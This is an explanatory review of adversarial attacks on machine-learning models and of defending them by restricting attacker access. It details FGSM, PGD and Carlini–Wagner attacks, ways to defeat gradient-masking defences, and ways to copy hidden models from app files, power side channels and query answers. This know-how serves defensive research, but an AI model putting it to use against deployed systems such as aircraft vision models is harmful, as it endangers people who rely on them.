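# Preventing adversarial attacks by limiting what the attacker can access

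## Adversarial attacks and the levels of attacker access

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The change is usually small. In image recognition, it can be too faint for a person to notice but still make the model misclassify the picture. The attack takes place after training, when the model is in use, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or procedure.

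The problem is older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to 2004 work on linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently found an efficient way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks. Researchers have since proposed many ways to make models harder to fool, but stronger attacks have broken many of these defenses.

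A different approach is to deny attackers what they need: the model's parameters, its training data, its answers to trial inputs, or physical access to the camera that feeds it. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, recommends this for systems such as cameras on aircraft. But Valentin thinks that even an attacker who can only run the model, as often as they like, is very hard to stop without severely restricting the model's use. The central questions about this defence are whether he is right and how severe the restrictions would have to be.

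### What counts as an adversarial example

Take a classifier f, a model that assigns an input x to one of several classes, and write c(x) for the correct class. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which for an image is a list of changes, one for each pixel value. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (the title is the usual abbreviation for a survey that systematises knowledge), distinguish two goals:

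- untargeted: f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), so that any wrong class will do;
- targeted: f(x + δ) = ŷ, where ŷ is a wrong class of the attacker's choosing.

In both cases the perturbation must satisfy ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖_p is the l_p norm of δ, a measure of its size, and most work uses p = 1, 2 or ∞. The l_1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, the l_2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, and the l_∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of ε = 1/255 in the l_∞ norm lets the attacker shift every pixel by at most one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The definition also assumes that the perturbation does not change the true class, c(x + δ) = c(x), because otherwise the model's new output might be correct.

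Some papers instead look for the smallest perturbation that achieves the attacker's goal. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) minimises ‖δ‖ subject to F(x + δ) = y*, where F is the network and y* is the output the attacker wants. With full knowledge of a small network for handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen output in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the input features on average. The paper also lists a weaker goal than misclassification, which is to lower the model's confidence. This can be enough when a system acts only above a confidence threshold.

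Many safety-critical models estimate a quantity instead of assigning a class. Valentin counts an attack on such a model as successful when its estimate ends up far from the true value, so somebody has to choose the error threshold. The norm limit is a laboratory convention, and real attackers don't have to keep to a small ε. For example, an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a great deal. Valentin himself objects that an l_p limit describes neither the disturbances that occur in nature nor those that a real attacker would choose.

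### Threat models and four levels of access

A threat model describes the attacker that a system is supposed to withstand: what they want, what they know and what they can do. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out that security can only be measured against a threat model. They describe a machine-learning system as a pipeline in which a sensor records something physical, software turns the recording into digital features, the model computes an output and another system acts on it. An attacker may interfere at any stage, and their success depends largely on what they can find out about the model.

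Attackers have the greatest advantage when they can read the model's parameters, architecture or gradients. This access is called model introspection, and an attack that uses it is a white-box attack. The gradients show how the model's error would change with each pixel, so the attacker can calculate a damaging perturbation instead of searching for one.

At the next level down, the attacker cannot inspect the model but has inference access, meaning that they can submit inputs and see the outputs. They also have the training data or similar data, which they can use to train a surrogate, a stand-in model that they can inspect. They craft the adversarial example on the surrogate, then use the real model's outputs to check whether it works and to help correct it.

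An attacker with only inference access is limited to inference-only attacks, in which they submit an input, look at the output, adjust the input and try again. The attack is score-based if the model returns confidence values and label-only if it returns only the predicted class. In a label-only attack, the attacker typically searches along the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

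An attacker with no model access, the lowest level, can neither inspect the model nor test inputs on it before the attack. Their only option is a transfer attack, in which they build an adversarial example on a surrogate model and present it to the target, hoping it works there too. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) explains that this can work because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others that perform the same task, even when the learning algorithms and training sets differ. The name "no model access" is slightly misleading, since the altered input must still reach the model.

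An attacker with more access can also use the attacks that require less. Someone who holds the parameters can run the model, so they can use every inference-only attack. Taking away introspection reduces this attacker's access but still leaves them the inference-only attacks.

Published work often labels these positions white-box, grey-box and black-box, but uses the labels inconsistently. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything, including the training data, while Valentin requires only information about the model. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), a study of models that recognise radio transmitters by their signals, describes two kinds of grey-box attacker: one who knows the model but lacks the data, and one who knows the data but not the model's structure. In *Keep It Real* (2025), which studies defences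 that compress an image before the model classifies it, a "black-box" attacker does not know about the defence but may use the classifier's gradients. Most other authors would call that a white-box attack. A claim that a system resists black-box attacks therefore means little unless its author lists what the attacker could read, run and collect.

### Valentin's argument for prevention

Valentin's thesis is about what a regulator should require before certifying a deep-learning system for use in an aircraft, a hospital or a power plant. Its running example is a model that uses a camera on an aircraft standing or moving on a runway. From a single image, the model estimates how far the aircraft is from its proper line, up to 10 metres to either side, and how far its nose is turned, up to 15 degrees either way. It has to work on different runways, in different light and with unforeseen objects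 in view. Outside those ranges, it should reject the image rather than give an estimate.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a small network that turns 8 × 16 pixel runway images into rudder commands. The researchers knew that such networks are vulnerable to adversarial attack and hoped the low resolution would help. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents a landing system that estimates its own uncertainty and rejects faulty outputs during operation. By 2026, when the *LARD 2.0* datasets and benchmarks for autonomous landing appeared, landing by vision alone was considered technically feasible, though developers still tended to rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

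Valentin begins by asking whether a certified model needs protection against adversarial examples at all. Training minimises the expected loss

E_(x,y)~D [ L(f(x), y) ],

that is, the average error L over inputs x and true values y drawn independently from one distribution D. Nobody draws an adversarial example from D. Somebody constructs it, pixel by pixel, to break the model. If the images that the camera records in normal operation do come from D, such an input will turn up by accident with minimal likelihood, and Valentin concludes that where there is no adversary there is no need for a defence.

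The argument depends on the assumption about D. Valentin's use case strains that assumption because he expects the camera to capture runways and lighting that were absent from the training data, which he handles with separate tests for unfamiliar inputs. His conclusion is therefore best read as the narrow claim that finely tuned perturbations do not arise by chance. A model may still fail on an ordinary image of a kind it has never processed. This reading is consistent with the 2016 analysis by Papernot and colleagues, who note that the usual guarantees of learning theory concern average error, so a model can have high test accuracy and still be badly wrong on rare inputs. An attacker deliberately searches for such inputs, which seldom arise by chance.

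For the rest of the argument, Valentin assumes an adversary who has access to the device that runs the model and can make any inferences with it, as many times as they like. What could still prevent the attack?

White-box attacks are the most powerful, so Valentin would first prevent users from inspecting the model's internals. The next attacks combine inference with access to the dataset, and the developer can partly mitigate them by keeping some or all of the data private. He considers the remaining attacks, which need only inference, "generally very hard to mitigate without severely restricting access to model inference".

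He then considers how an attack reaches the model in the physical world. The attacker must modify either the hardware, for instance the camera sensor, or the objects in front of it. Against someone with access to the hardware, certification of any kind becomes close to impossible in his view, since this person could equally well exchange components, rewrite the code or damage the machine. Combining the three types of attack with the two routes gives his table of prevention strategies:

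| Type of attack | Attacker alters objects in the scene | Attacker alters the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | deny model introspection | deny model introspection |
| Attack with inference access | feasible | keep the attacker away from the sensor |
| Attack without model access | withhold the dataset | keep the attacker away from the sensor |

Five of the six cells list a countermeasure, and the other contains the word "feasible", meaning that the attack remains possible. Someone who can run the model freely and place or alter objects in the camera's view may find an input that works. Valentin could offer no access restriction against this except restricting inference itself.

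That cell matters because even if the developer hides the parameters, as the top row advises, an attacker who holds the device can still run the model. This puts the attacker in the middle row, where the attack is feasible. Hiding the parameters makes the attack slower and perhaps less reliable but, under Valentin's own assumption about the attacker, not impossible. The case for hiding them depends on how much slower the attack becomes, which is an empirical question.

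The thesis is also inconsistent about the dataset. In the prose, Valentin pairs dataset restriction with attackers who have both the data and inference access, but in the table he assigns it to attackers with no model access. The two descriptions can be partly reconciled because both fit a transfer attack, in which the attacker needs data to build a surrogate model and then at least one chance to present the result to the target. Bitton and colleagues describe such an attacker, who trains a surrogate on the target's own training data and needs only "very limited query access". But an attacker who holds the device and can run it without limit never belongs in the table's no-access category. Keeping the dataset secret from that attacker removes a shortcut, but they can still mount an attack using inference alone.

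Valentin assumes that the attacker has access to the device, but also says that physical access to the sensor and the computer must be prevented. One way to reconcile these assumptions is to suppose that there are two devices. An attacker could buy or borrow one unit, experiment on it, and then use the result to attack a second unit by changing something in its surroundings, without ever touching it. The thesis does not make this distinction, but its assumptions fit together best for a product sold in many identical copies.

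For certification, Valentin recommends obfuscating the model enough to keep its parameters from an adversary, limiting access to the data where this is needed to reduce the attack surface further, and preventing physical access to the sensor or computer. He would leave formal robustness proofs out of the requirements for now, because he finds them conceptually incomplete and they often require too much computation. In his closing chapter, he recommends more simply that access to the model's internals and the data be prohibited, and that attacks be treated as a substantial risk only if that cannot be done. This is more confident than the table justifies, because an attack rated "feasible" there can still come from someone with access to neither.

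Valentin argues from published attacks, many of which rest on experiments, but he reports no experiment on the restrictions themselves. He did not measure how much longer an attack takes when a runway model is hidden, or how many transfer attacks fail when a dataset is withheld. The entries in the table are hypotheses about what each restriction would achieve.

### Finer classifications of access

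In a 2015 paper, Papernot and colleagues use five categories of attacker rather than the table's three, ranked by strength. The strongest attacker has the training data and the full network. The second has the network and its parameters but no data. The third can collect a dataset from the same distribution as the original. The fourth can use the network as an "oracle", feeding it inputs and reading off the classes. The weakest has only a collection of inputs and outputs that someone else chose. Papernot and colleagues compare the fourth attacker to a codebreaker who can have their own messages encrypted, and the weakest to one who has only intercepted some messages.

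Two details matter for Valentin's table. First, an attacker with data does not need the developer's own files, because similar data will do. Someone without access to the developer's archive can still photograph runways. Second, the description of an oracle attacker includes the number or rate of trials allowed, and Valentin's attacker has unlimited trials. Limiting them with a query budget would give a system's owner options between allowing unrestricted use of the model and allowing none.

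The 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues separates factors that Valentin's rows combine. It sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the model, access to the training data, and contact with the model's input and output. An attacker may control the input and see the output, control the input without seeing the output, or influence the input only through the pipeline, as when a printed picture must still work after being photographed. For each of the six combinations in its table, the survey cites at least one published attack that caused wrong predictions, even for an attacker with no knowledge of the model and no training data who can reach it only through the pipeline. Denying one kind of access had therefore not ruled out attacks, although a successful demonstration is little evidence of the resources an attack requires or its reliability in practice.

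Suya and colleagues leave white-box attacks aside and classify 164 others, all against image classifiers. They use four criteria:

- whether the attacker can query the model interactively before the final attempt;
- what each query returns, which may be the predicted class alone, confidence values for the few likeliest classes, or confidence values for every class;
- how closely the attacker's own data overlap with the training data (not at all, partly or completely);
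- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

They treat the availability of ready-made models separately, because an attacker who downloads one benefits from data that someone else gathered. Even an attacker with no data can then start with a good surrogate, which weakens the case for restricting datasets where public models exist for the same task.

Their clearest example of unlimited queries is close to Valentin's assumption. The attacker has the model on their own hardware, but inside a secure enclave, a region of memory that the processor isolates so that a program can run there with its contents hidden from the device's owner. Even if the parameters are safe there, the owner can query the model for as long as they wish and may receive the full set of confidence values each time. At the other extreme is a malware author who wants to evade a victim's detector but cannot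 test a file against it beforehand.

Suya and colleagues found no attacks for half of the table's 24 combinations of data and access. Those combinations are not necessarily safe. Several describe common situations, such as an attacker with plenty of roughly similar images from the internet, and researchers may have neglected them. Many commercial services answer interactive queries with only the top few confidence values, yet Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for this setting. They adapted another method to it, and their version clearly outperformed the existing attack when each was allowed 100,000 queries. But it did worse than an existing label-only attack, which uses less information. Because an attacker could ignore the confidence values and use the label-only method, the small number of attacks designed for a given kind of access is a poor guide to how well that restriction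 protects.

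## What an attacker gains from seeing inside the model

A white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters, can compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. This gradient is a list with one number for each input value, showing how fast the output changes as that value rises. Developers routinely compute gradients during training to adjust the parameters, but the attacker uses them to adjust the input instead.

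### An example with three inputs

Suppose a model computes the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.2

and assigns class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. At x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) the score is 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.5, so the model answers A. The attacker wants B and may change each input by at most 0.15.

An attacker who can read the model can work out the attack without running it. They know that the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), so to lower the score they reduce x₁, raise x₂ and reduce x₃, each by the full 0.15. The new input is (0.35, 0.55, 0.05), which scores 0.7 − 0.55 + 0.025 − 0.2 = −0.025, so the model outputs B.

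Without the weights, the attacker must guess which inputs to raise and which to lower. There are eight combinations, and only one works. The next best moves x₃ the wrong way and leaves the score at 0.125, still in class A. Smaller changes don't help, because the score is linear and falls furthest when every input moves as far as it can.

The attacker can also use the weights to calculate how small the change can be. With a limit of ε on the change to each input, the attacker can lower the score by up to (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε, so any ε of at least 0.5/3.5, about 0.143, is enough. An attacker who is wrong only about the third weight's sign lowers the score by 2.5ε and needs an ε of 0.2. This is 40% larger, but the attack is still possible if nobody enforces the limit.

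### Why blind guessing gets worse with more inputs

An attacker who has to guess whether to raise or lower each of n inputs faces 2ⁿ combinations. That number exaggerates the difficulty, since several combinations may succeed, and comparing how far the score moves is more informative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a linear model whose weights have average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in the right direction, the score shifts by εmn. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the change to each input stays within ε, so imperceptible changes to a large image can add up to a different answer.

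Changes with random signs mostly cancel. Their expected effect is zero, and if the weights are similar in size, the typical shift is only about εm√n. The informed attacker therefore gains a factor of roughly √n, which is about 500 for a 299 × 299 colour image with 268,203 input values.

The chance of guessing successfully also falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose all weights have the same magnitude and the attacker may use twice the smallest ε that would work with perfect knowledge. A guess then succeeds if at least three quarters of its signs are right. This happens about 5% of the time with 10 inputs and about three times in ten million with 100 inputs.

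Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise of size ε = 0.25 added to each pixel, then attacked them using the gradient. The error rate under this attack was 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Training on gradient-based examples instead reduced it to 17.9%. The random noise had evidently almost never pointed in the harmful direction, so the networks had learned little about resisting changes in that direction.

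These calculations describe an attacker who gets no feedback. An attacker with inference access can use the model's answers to correct each guess, so the advantage of white-box access is much smaller than √n.

### Three white-box algorithms

The method used on the three-input model generalises directly. Goodfellow and colleagues call it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

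L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and y is the correct answer. The attacker runs the model on x, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. They keep only the sign of each derivative and move every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This takes one forward and one backward pass. For a model like Valentin's, which estimates a position instead of choosing a class, L could be the squared error of the estimate, and the steps would be the same.

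For a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within a size limit ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a linear model that separates 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough for the same reasoning to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. It reports that the original image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. FGSM often works anyway, but the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to how the network behaves at distance ε.

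Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y))),

where α is the step size and Π brings the result back inside the permitted region. The procedure is:

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
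2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Recomputing the gradient after each step gains nothing on the three-input model, because the gradient is the same everywhere, but it helps on a deep network. Mądry and colleagues attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, that they had trained to resist such attacks. With ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. They conjecture, without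 proof, that no other attack using only gradients will do much better.

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and look for the largest error. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class t. Their l₂ attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), with g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

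The Z values are logits, the raw class scores that the network's last step, the softmax, converts into probabilities. While some other class scores higher than t, g is positive and pushes the search towards t. The constant κ sets how far t's logit must exceed the others, and a higher value makes the adversarial examples more likely to fool other models too. The constant c balances the attacker's two aims, and Carlini and Wagner find a suitable value by binary search. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which can take any value.

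For the three-input model, the smallest change as measured by the l₂ norm is about (−0.19, +0.10, −0.05). Its length is 0.218, compared with 0.260 for the change of 0.15 in every coordinate. The largest part of the change is in x₁, which has the largest weight.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions for their attack, and the best fooled the model with about a third as much distortion as the worst. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier attacks had favoured. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around the original images and rose to about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial examples. An attack can therefore fail because the attacker chose an unhelpful loss, even when a tiny change to the image would fool the model.

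### How large the advantage is in practice

A white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack, so a competent one should never do worse than a black-box attacker. How much better they do depends heavily on whether the model is defended and whether the black-box attacker can query it.

Against undefended image classifiers, an attacker who can only query the model succeeds almost as often as one who can see inside it. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists results for Square Attack against ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photographs. Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It succeeded on 99.8% of images with an average of 401 queries, under a budget of 10,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 0.05 in the l_∞ norm. A white-box attacker under the same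 perturbation limit could improve on that success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) likewise reports that Square Attack succeeded about as often as PGD, a white-box attack, on two smaller image datasets. An attacker with the parameters would still not need the queries, and could probably succeed with a smaller perturbation.

Transfer attacks do much worse against models trained to resist attack. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on robust ImageNet models at ε = 4/255, about a third of the limit in the ResNet-50 result. Even the most advanced attacks had little success. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer methods, fell from 87.39% on an undefended model to 2.17% on one with a defence published in 2020. Models built to withstand AutoAttack also resisted black-box attacks better. *Beyond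 Accuracy* (2025) describes AutoAttack as a bundle of three gradient-based attacks and Square Attack.

Attacks that rely on surrogate models are weak partly because the surrogates are poorly chosen. When Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker robust surrogates, success rose by 6.49 percentage points on average. The success rate of BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates with feedback from the target, rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust models. Developers who publish robust models therefore also give attackers better surrogates.

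The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues allows a direct comparison of transfer with white-box access, although the experiment is old. The attack, the number of steps and the limit of ε = 8 all stayed the same, and only the model on which they computed the gradients changed:

| Where the seven-step PGD attack gets its gradients | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| The target itself | 50.0% |
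| A copy trained separately in the same way | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |

Using a surrogate trained in the same way as the target, the attacker did about 60% of the damage that full access allowed, compared with almost none using an ordinary surrogate. The attacker made no trial queries to the target in these transfer attacks.

Recent results in other fields vary as much. *Fluently Lying* (2026) reports that white-box attacks had an extreme effect on an object detector and transfer attacks had virtually none, but its experiments did not include query-based attacks. Two query-based attacks did less damage to *FrameShield* (2025), a detector of unusual events in video, than 1,000 steps of PGD did. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) found a smaller difference on a defended malware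 detector. Attacks that did not use gradients succeeded in 18.7–31.5% of cases, which the paper describes as comparable to or lower than its gradient-based results. Square Attack succeeded 24.3% of the time and needed 2,847 queries on average, about seven times as many as on the undefended ResNet-50, though the two tasks are too different for that ratio to mean much. On both models, an attacker without the parameters needed queries that a white-box attacker could avoid.

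### Secret parameters and useless gradients

Valentin says that keeping users from the parameters and architecture effectively removes white-box attacks. This is true in a narrow sense, because an attacker can't calculate a model's gradient without first recovering its parameters. But the attacker can still run the same algorithms on a surrogate model. Suppose the attacker in the three-input example has trained a surrogate with weights (1.5, −0.8, 0.9). All three weights differ from the real model's but have the same signs, so FGSM produces the same perturbation as before, and it flips the real model's answer.

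Secrecy is easily confused with gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker who may have complete access to the model. Suppose the developer publishes the three-input model but has it output 1 for a positive score and 0 otherwise. The output is now flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The decision boundary hasn't moved, however, so the point (0.35, 0.55, 0.05) is still in class B. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describe masking as breaking the attacker's optimiser without substantially moving the decision boundary. An attacker can get past it by computing gradients on an unmasked surrogate, as *Wild Patterns* (2017) also notes.

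Defensive distillation is the best-known case. The developer trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities, using a softmax that divides the logits by a constant. This reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that standard attacks failed only because the method made the logits very large. They scaled the logits back down, made two other minor changes to the attack, and got the network to classify 96.4% of digit images as the class they chose, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their later attack on the logits succeeded every time. High-confidence adversarial examples made on an unprotected network also fooled the distilled one.

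Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attack without offering a formal proof. Seven depended on unusable gradients, and Athalye and colleagues had a remedy for each cause:

- Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as one that cleans up the image before classification. The attacker runs this step normally in the forward direction and replaces it with a smooth approximation when working backwards. If the step returns an image close to the one it received, the approximation can simply be "no change".
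- Others transform the image at random, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- A third group runs the image through a long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit on the way back. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of another variable for which this doesn't happen.

The attacks completely overcame six of the seven defenses, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55% accuracy. All of these attackers had the full model, so the study did not directly test the effect of hiding parameters. But it shows that a low white-box success rate may reflect a weak attack.

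Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking. One is a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box attack, which should be impossible if the white-box attacker makes full use of their access. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates this with a model trained on adversarial examples, in which examples transferred from another model caused more error than examples computed on the model itself. Other signs are that one large step works better than many small ones and that a much larger ε doesn't improve the attack. Many researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that their own gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases, and that a defence which injects random noise may pass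 the checks while still relying on masking.

Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that some classifiers trained on voting datasets were so confident that they output exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other. Numerical rounding then made their gradients zero, so they appeared more robust than they were until the researchers used a modified loss. A developer who tested such a model with standard PGD might overestimate its robustness, and then hide its parameters believing that little depended on keeping them secret.

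### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for secrecy

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Cryptographers accept this as a basic rule, so they publish the algorithm and keep only a short key secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule to machine learning, arguing that nobody can reasonably expect the workings of a defence to stay secret, even when attackers have only black-box access.

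The objection to hiding a model's parameters depends on whether the parameters can serve as a secret key. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender some secrets, but say that a secret should generally be easy to replace after a leak, and that an attacker should not be able to extract information about it by querying the system.

Parameters are hard to replace, because the developer would have to train a new network and, for a certified aircraft system, presumably certify it again. Even then the replacement might not help much, because an attacker who had stolen the old model could use it as a surrogate for the new one. In the third row of the CIFAR-10 table, which is nearly this situation, attacks computed on a separately trained copy reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%. Retraining a network in the same way therefore seems to leave the stolen parameters with much of their value, unlike changing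 a cryptographic key, which makes the old key useless. The other condition is also doubtful, because every answer a model gives carries some information about its parameters.

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, publish both the classifier and the defence and keep secret only the key to a transformation of the data. They report good results against well-known attacks by adversaries with partial or no knowledge of the system. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence has to withstand attacks designed specifically against it, and by that standard these results are weak evidence.

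The reply to Kerckhoffs is that secrecy can be worth having without being sufficient. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reads the principle as a warning against relying mainly on obscurity, not against using it as one measure among many. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) disputes the principle itself. It points out that the usual assumptions make security a game that favours the attacker, who may probe the system freely and needs only one weakness, while the defender must cover them all.

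The reply has some practical support. In the 2017 competition that Kurakin and colleagues organised, separate teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The winning defence removed noise from images before classifying them. This kind of defence is known to fail when the attacker has white-box access and knows the defence is there, but it did well against opponents who lacked that access.

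Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a model against white-box attackers because robustness to them implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. A developer can follow this advice and still hide the parameters after testing, so that attackers need more queries or must rely on less reliable transfer attacks. How much this helps depends on the attacker. For someone who must send every trial image to a monitored service, a few hundred queries may be expensive or conspicuous. Valentin's attacker has the device and can run it without limit. If it processed ten images a second and were as easy to fool as the undefended ResNet-50, the average 401 queries would take about 40 seconds.

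## How hidden models are copied, leaked and protected

Hiding a model's parameters prevents white-box attacks only while nobody else has a copy. Attackers can find the parameters in a file, infer them from a chip's power consumption, calculate them from the model's answers or steal them from the developer. Sometimes the developer publishes them. An attacker who wants adversarial examples also doesn't need an exact copy, because a close approximation can serve as a surrogate.

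### Model files on phones and other devices

A product that runs a model offline must include the model, usually as a file. If the file is unprotected, an attacker with a copy of the software and ordinary machine-learning tools can read every parameter.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and US app markets. Of the apps that ran machine learning on the phone, 41% left their models unprotected, and many of the others were weakly protected. Some developers shipped the same encrypted model in several apps, so anyone who recovered it from one app had it for all of them. The researchers could also recover encrypted models with what they describe as unsophisticated analysis. They warn that a leaked model can help an attacker get past authentication that relies on it. The figures are six years old and cover phone apps, so they are weak evidence of how carefully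 an aircraft supplier protects its files.

Encrypting the stored model file, known as encryption at rest, protects the weights on a device stolen while it is switched off. But an ordinary processor can't compute with encrypted weights, so the software has to decrypt them before use. The key and the decrypted weights are then both on the device, where an owner who controls the operating system can look for them.

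### Power, timing and other side channels

A side channel is a physical by-product of a computation, such as its duration, its power consumption or its electromagnetic radiation, that reveals something about the data. An attacker usually needs physical access to the device to measure power or radiation, but timing can be easier to observe. In 2020, Wei and colleagues showed that an attacker who shared a server with a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers.

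Attackers can recover a model's architecture more easily than its weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reviews physical attacks that identified a network's layer types, activation functions and overall structure. Attacks on the weights had recovered only a few of them, mostly from the first layers of small models, and Qaiss and colleagues know of none that extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from a device.

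To find out why, they simulated correlation power analysis, a standard way of stealing cryptographic keys. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the bits it is processing. The attacker records this consumption while the chip processes known inputs, then looks for the guess at a secret value that best fits the recordings. Even with noise-free measurements in the simulation, recovering a simple network's exact weights could take more than 150,000 recordings, compared with fewer than ten for an AES cipher key.

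One cause is rounding. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart. If a running total stands at 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at exactly 8, so the attacker can't distinguish a weight that contributes 0.001 from one that contributes 0.003. Another cause is that a network discards information as it processes an input. The values in its deeper layers vary less from input to input, which gives the attacker less to compare.

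An approximate copy that matched the original's accuracy took far fewer recordings. An eight-layer network needed 5,000, and VGG-11, a standard image classifier with 11 layers, needed 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the paper's count, 200,000 were not enough. A little noise could multiply the number by a hundred, and at realistic noise levels the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings. At ten inferences a second, that would take over eleven days. These figures describe one technique, and a better one could lower them. For now, an attacker trying to copy a large model from a device is more likely to succeed by looking for the model's file than by measuring the device's power use.

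### Why a ReLU network's answers reveal its weights

An attacker can extract a model through queries alone, without its file or a probe. Attacks that aim to recover the exact parameters rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output therefore changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, and then the rate changes abruptly.

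Take a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 0.5.

If the attacker holds x₂ at 0 and raises x₁ from 0, the output stays at 0.5 until x₁ reaches 0.5, then climbs by 6 for every unit of x₁. At that point, the slope in the x₂ direction also changes, from 0 to −3. The two changes in slope, 6 and −3, have the same ratio as the neuron's weights, 2 : −1. The position of the kink gives the bias, because the weighted sum must be zero there: 2 × 0.5 − 0 + b = 0, so b = −1. The attacker can't tell whether the neuron has weights (2, −1), a bias of −1 and an output multiplier of 3, or twice those weights and bias and half the multiplier. This doesn't matter, because both versions compute the same function.

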